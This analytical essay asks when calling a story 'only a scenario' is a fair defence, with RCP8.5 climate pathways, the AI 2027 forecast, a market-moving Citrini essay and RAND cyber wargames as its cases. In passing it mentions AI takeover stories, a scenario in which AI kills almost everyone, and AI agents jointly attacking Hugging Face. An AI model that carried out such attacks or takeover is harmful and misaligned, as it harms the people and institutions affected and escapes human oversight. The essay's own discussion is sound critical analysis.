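Officials who leave a wargame convinced that AI could seize the electricity grid may have noticed a real weakness, or they may have mistaken a story for a forecast. Writers whose readers make that mistake often reply that it was only a scenario. RAND can fairly say this because it never predicted that AI agents would attack Los Angeles. But a writer who did make a prediction could say the same thing after it proved wrong. Climate scientists have argued about both problems for years because of a pathway called RCP8.5.

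### How a high pathway became "business as usual"

Climate modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas the world will emit, because nobody knows. Scientists agreed on four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) up to 2100 so that different teams could compare results. The number in each name is the extra heating at the end of the century, in watts per square metre. The designers chose an even number of pathways so that there would be no obvious middle one, and they warned in 2011 that the pathways were not forecasts.

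RCP8.5 was the highest of the four. Riahi, Rao and colleagues, who developed it, wrote in *RCP 8.5* (2011) that its main purpose was to supply input for climate models. They imagined a world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow growth in incomes, slow technological progress and no climate policy, in which coal use rose almost tenfold.

Some later studies treated RCP8.5 as the future the world was heading for. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korea, labels it "Business As Usual" and compares it with the milder RCP4.5 to estimate what policy could achieve. The benefit of a policy is the damage without it minus the damage with it, so starting from an unusually bad future makes the policy look better than it is.

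*Distribution of economic damages due to climate-driven sea-level rise across European regions* uses the same high pathway as the South Korea study, but states that it is examining Europe under severe stress and not predicting what will happen. If emissions turn out much lower, the researchers who studied Europe can fairly reply that it was only a scenario, but those who studied South Korea can't.

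*On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 article by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, partly blames poor communication between the energy modellers who write emissions scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. It says RCP8.5 was always meant as a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. That simplifies the history a little, because Riahi and colleagues had themselves called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They seem to have meant that it included no climate policy and made cautious assumptions about technology, but a climate scientist could easily have taken the phrase to mean the expected future.

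### A bad forecast or a useful extreme?

In 2020 Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy argued that RCP8.5 was the best pathway for assessing risks up to 2050. They wrote, "If RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it." According to *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, Woodwell Climate's summary of their article, total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, which was also the best fit with current and stated policies until mid-century.

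Their focus on 2050 was reasonable, since a bank granting a 30-year mortgage on a beach house in 2020 did not need to know about 2100. But a match over 15 years is weak evidence about the end of the century, because the pathways start from the same emissions and take a long time to separate. The good early record of *AI 2027* has the same limitation. Because the three had defended RCP8.5 by its accuracy, they had little ground to object when others scored it as a forecast.

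In *BAU wow wow*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think the change would be very substantive. He was right about climate models, because their results depend on the emissions and not on what the emissions are called. But when a government estimates what a policy is worth, the choice of baseline can determine the answer.

The case against the pathway grew stronger. Hausfather and colleagues recall that in 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. "It is only a scenario" is not a fair defence against that criticism, because a scenario has to be possible. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) estimated a chance well below 1% that emissions in 2100 would exceed those of SSP5-8.5, the pathway's successor.

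In April 2026, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, including Riahi, called emissions that high "implausible" and set a lower top scenario for the next round of climate research. They cited cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

The Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* (2026) quotes a 16 May post by President Trump saying that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" A year earlier, a White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) said that government agencies had relied on an "unrealistic worst-case climate scenario" to justify policies that held back the energy industry.

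Trump's post treated RCP8.5, an input for climate models, as a failed prediction, a mistake some scientists had made easier by calling it business as usual. The White House complaint is fair if an agency took RCP8.5 as the expected future, but not if the agency used it to check whether a sea wall would hold. Very high warming is still possible, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than scientists expect. For the new high scenario, Hausfather and colleagues give a central estimate of 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C.

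### The year in the title

The AI Futures Project has had similar trouble with the title of *AI 2027*. In comments on the project's blog, one reader complained that Daniel Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year left, "maybe two". Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, because the team had published probability distributions and its medians were later than 2027. The reader replied that the team's own announcement had mentioned an intelligence explosion in late 2027, and that the number had become the team's "claim to fame". He suggested a tracker on the front page to show how the forecast was changing.

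Kokotajlo described what the team had published correctly, but the reader was also right about what people had heard. Far more people see a title than open a technical supplement, so writers who put a year in the title are partly responsible for how readers take it. Still, the team has not defended the story by calling it only a scenario. It said beforehand that it was aiming for accuracy, and it has since graded its own predictions.

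If its story had not come true by 2028, a less scrupulous team could say the story had only been a thought experiment. If the story had come true, the team would presumably have taken credit for the forecast. A writer who counts hits as forecasts and misses as scenarios will have a perfect record, however bad the predictions were.

### An essay that moved the stock market

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarised it in Fortune, AI has displaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. The subtitle, which Greenberg quotes in *How Dangerous Is This Market?*, described the essay as a "Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future".

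The next day the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the main reason but noted that its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the dip might be the first *partly* caused by a self-published work of fiction.

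The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. The broadcast occasionally reminded listeners that it was a drama, but Krugman writes that thousands of Americans panicked anyway. (Some historians think newspapers exaggerated the panic.)

Investors could have sold because of the essay without mistaking it for a forecast. If it convinced them that a 38% fall in share prices was five percentage points more likely than they had thought, that alone would justify a fall of 1.9% (0.05 × 38%). According to Lichtenberg's *People are getting fake news on their phones* (2026), the S&P 500 was down by less than 2% over the whole month, and investors were already nervous because new AI tools had cut the value of software companies by $2 trillion. We therefore can't tell from the fall in prices how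 many people misread the essay.

Calling the essay a scenario was a good answer to anyone who accused Citrini of making a prediction, but not to critics who thought the story made no sense. Lichtenberg reports that Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times saw a contradiction in it, because if AI produces an enormous amount, consumption or investment has to rise too. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that prices would fall until most people could afford the new goods and services. Both critics may be wrong, since prices can take years to adjust and people can be out of work in the meantime. But they were arguing that the crisis *could not* happen as described, and Citrini would have to defend the essay's economics to answer them.

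### Thirty years of imagined cyberattacks

Lawson (2026) writes in *The Day After 2* that AI companies' "day after" exercises, which rehearse the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack, follow an old pattern. In 1983, 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. RAND later used the name for a planning method, and in 1996 it published a study that imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Many similar scenarios followed. Officials ran some in secret, broadcasters showed others on live television, and a few were little more than advertising for security companies.

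Lawson mainly objects that journalists treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. Readers see serious people rehearsing for a disaster and conclude that it must be coming, although nobody has learned anything new about the attackers. He also thinks the stories serve the people who pay for them. An AI company that rehearses a catastrophe is telling members of Congress a story it wants them to hear, much as Shell took its oil scenarios to governments.

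An exercise about an attack is not evidence that the attack is likely. An AI company's decision to hold one might be weak evidence, because the company knows what its unreleased models can do, but it is weaker still if the company benefits from the fear. That benefit is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong.

Lawson points out that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the current war. This criticism treats RAND's 1996 exercise as a forecast, which is the mistake Trump made about RCP8.5. The record of the 30 years since the exercise is better evidence. If the chance of a cyber catastrophe had been 10% every year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been about 4% (0.9³⁰). At 1% a year, it would have been about 74%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against repeated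 claims that one was imminent, but hardly any evidence against preparing for a rare one. The record is also less informative once attackers have new tools.

AI agents may turn out to be such tools. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but they targeted one company, whereas the AI companies are rehearsing for an attack that cuts off banking, power or water. AI could also mainly make ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent, and a government that has prepared only for one enormous blackout would be badly prepared for those.

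Lawson accepts that people have to plan for things that have never happened, and quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Before July 2026, a security team would have found no past examples of hundreds of AI agents jointly attacking a company. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones. That is a good reason to hold scenario exercises, but a company that wants Congress to act should also bring test results and records of real incidents.

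### Stories that change what happens

A scenario can also affect whether it comes true. It is self-defeating if it frightens people into preventing the disaster it describes, and self-fulfilling if people's reactions help bring it about. Either effect makes it hard to judge the writer afterwards.

The writer of a failed forecast can always claim that the warning worked. Hausfather and colleagues show how to check such a claim. Their central estimate for the new medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies, is 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5. But the older scenarios without climate policy averaged about 3.5°C, so the researchers credit policy and technology with only about 0.7°C. The other 1.0°C comes from using an extreme pathway as the baseline. Even the 0.7°C isn't all due to climate warnings, because governments had been funding solar research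 since the 1970s.

If AI has not taken over by 2035, writers of takeover stories will be tempted to claim some credit. Nobody has a set of estimates of what would have happened without their stories, so they would need more specific evidence, such as a safety rule that officials adopted after reading one.

The Citrini essay raised the opposite worry, that a scenario could help cause the crisis it describes. Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, warned in the same week that falling share prices could damage the economy, whereas normally a weak economy brings down share prices. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall, lasting through the second quarter of 2026, would reduce American economic growth by about half a percentage point. In proportion, a 2% fall would reduce it by about a tenth of a point, so an essay would have to frighten investors far more than this one did to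 cause the crisis it described.

Stories about a race to build AI could do more harm, because a government's best choice may depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race or hold back. Each scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If q is the probability that the other government races, the average scores are:

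- Hold back: 3(1 − q) = 3 − 3q
- Race: 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q

Holding back is better only if q is below 50%. If a convincing story raised both governments' estimates of q from 40% to 60%, both would race, even though both would have preferred that neither did. The writer would then seem to have predicted the race.

But in *AI 2027* the race ends with AI killing almost everyone. Suppose both governments believe this, and each expects a score of −10 if either races. Holding back is then better for each unless the other is certain to race. So the effect of a race story depends on whether readers are more impressed by how close the rival is or by how little control the winner has. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise split in much the same way.

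Nobody appears to have tested what *AI 2027* does to officials' opinions. There is reason for some concern, because the port experts came to favour investments that suited the scenario they had just studied. Writers can reduce the danger by also showing how the countries might hold back. The AI Futures Project did this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, but not until 15 months after *AI 2027*.

### Testing the defence

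Whether "it is only a scenario" is a fair reply depends mostly on what the writer did before anyone objected.

- *Did the writer state the purpose beforehand?* A foreword or a subtitle counts. An interview given after the story has failed does not.
- *Did the writer offer alternatives?* A single story can easily become the expected future. The alternatives also have to differ on the point in dispute. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same events up to the committee's vote, so they offer no alternative view of when AI will automate research.
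- *Which claims can critics still refute?* A scenario's writer doesn't claim that the events will happen, but does claim that they could. Critics can still show that a fact about the present is wrong, or that one step would not lead to the next. Van Vuuren and colleagues go further and define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", so for them even including a scenario in the set is a claim that can turn out to be wrong.

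| Text | Purpose stated beforehand | Alternatives | Still open to refutation | Is the defence fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 as input for climate models | Yes, though its makers also called it business as usual | Three other pathways | Whether there is enough coal | Mostly |
| RCP8.5 in the South Korean study | Yes, as business as usual | A milder pathway, as the result of policy | Whether emissions were heading that way | No |
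| *AI 2027* | Yes, as a forecast | A second ending with the same early dates | Dates, numbers and steps | No, and its writers don't rely on it |
| The Citrini essay | Yes, as a thought exercise | None | Whether spending could collapse while output grows | Yes, against the charge of a false prediction |

The defence can be fair for some claims in a text but not for others. A writer might say in advance that the month and the company in a takeover story are illustrative, but that AI will be doing most AI research by 2028. If that doesn't happen, the forecast was wrong, even if the rest of the story was meant only as a scenario.

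The defence also doesn't automatically cover people who use the writer's story. A minister who moves money from flood defences to AI security because of a scenario is relying on a judgement about which danger is greater. If someone challenges the decision, the minister can't answer that it was only a scenario, because the decision took real money from flood defences.
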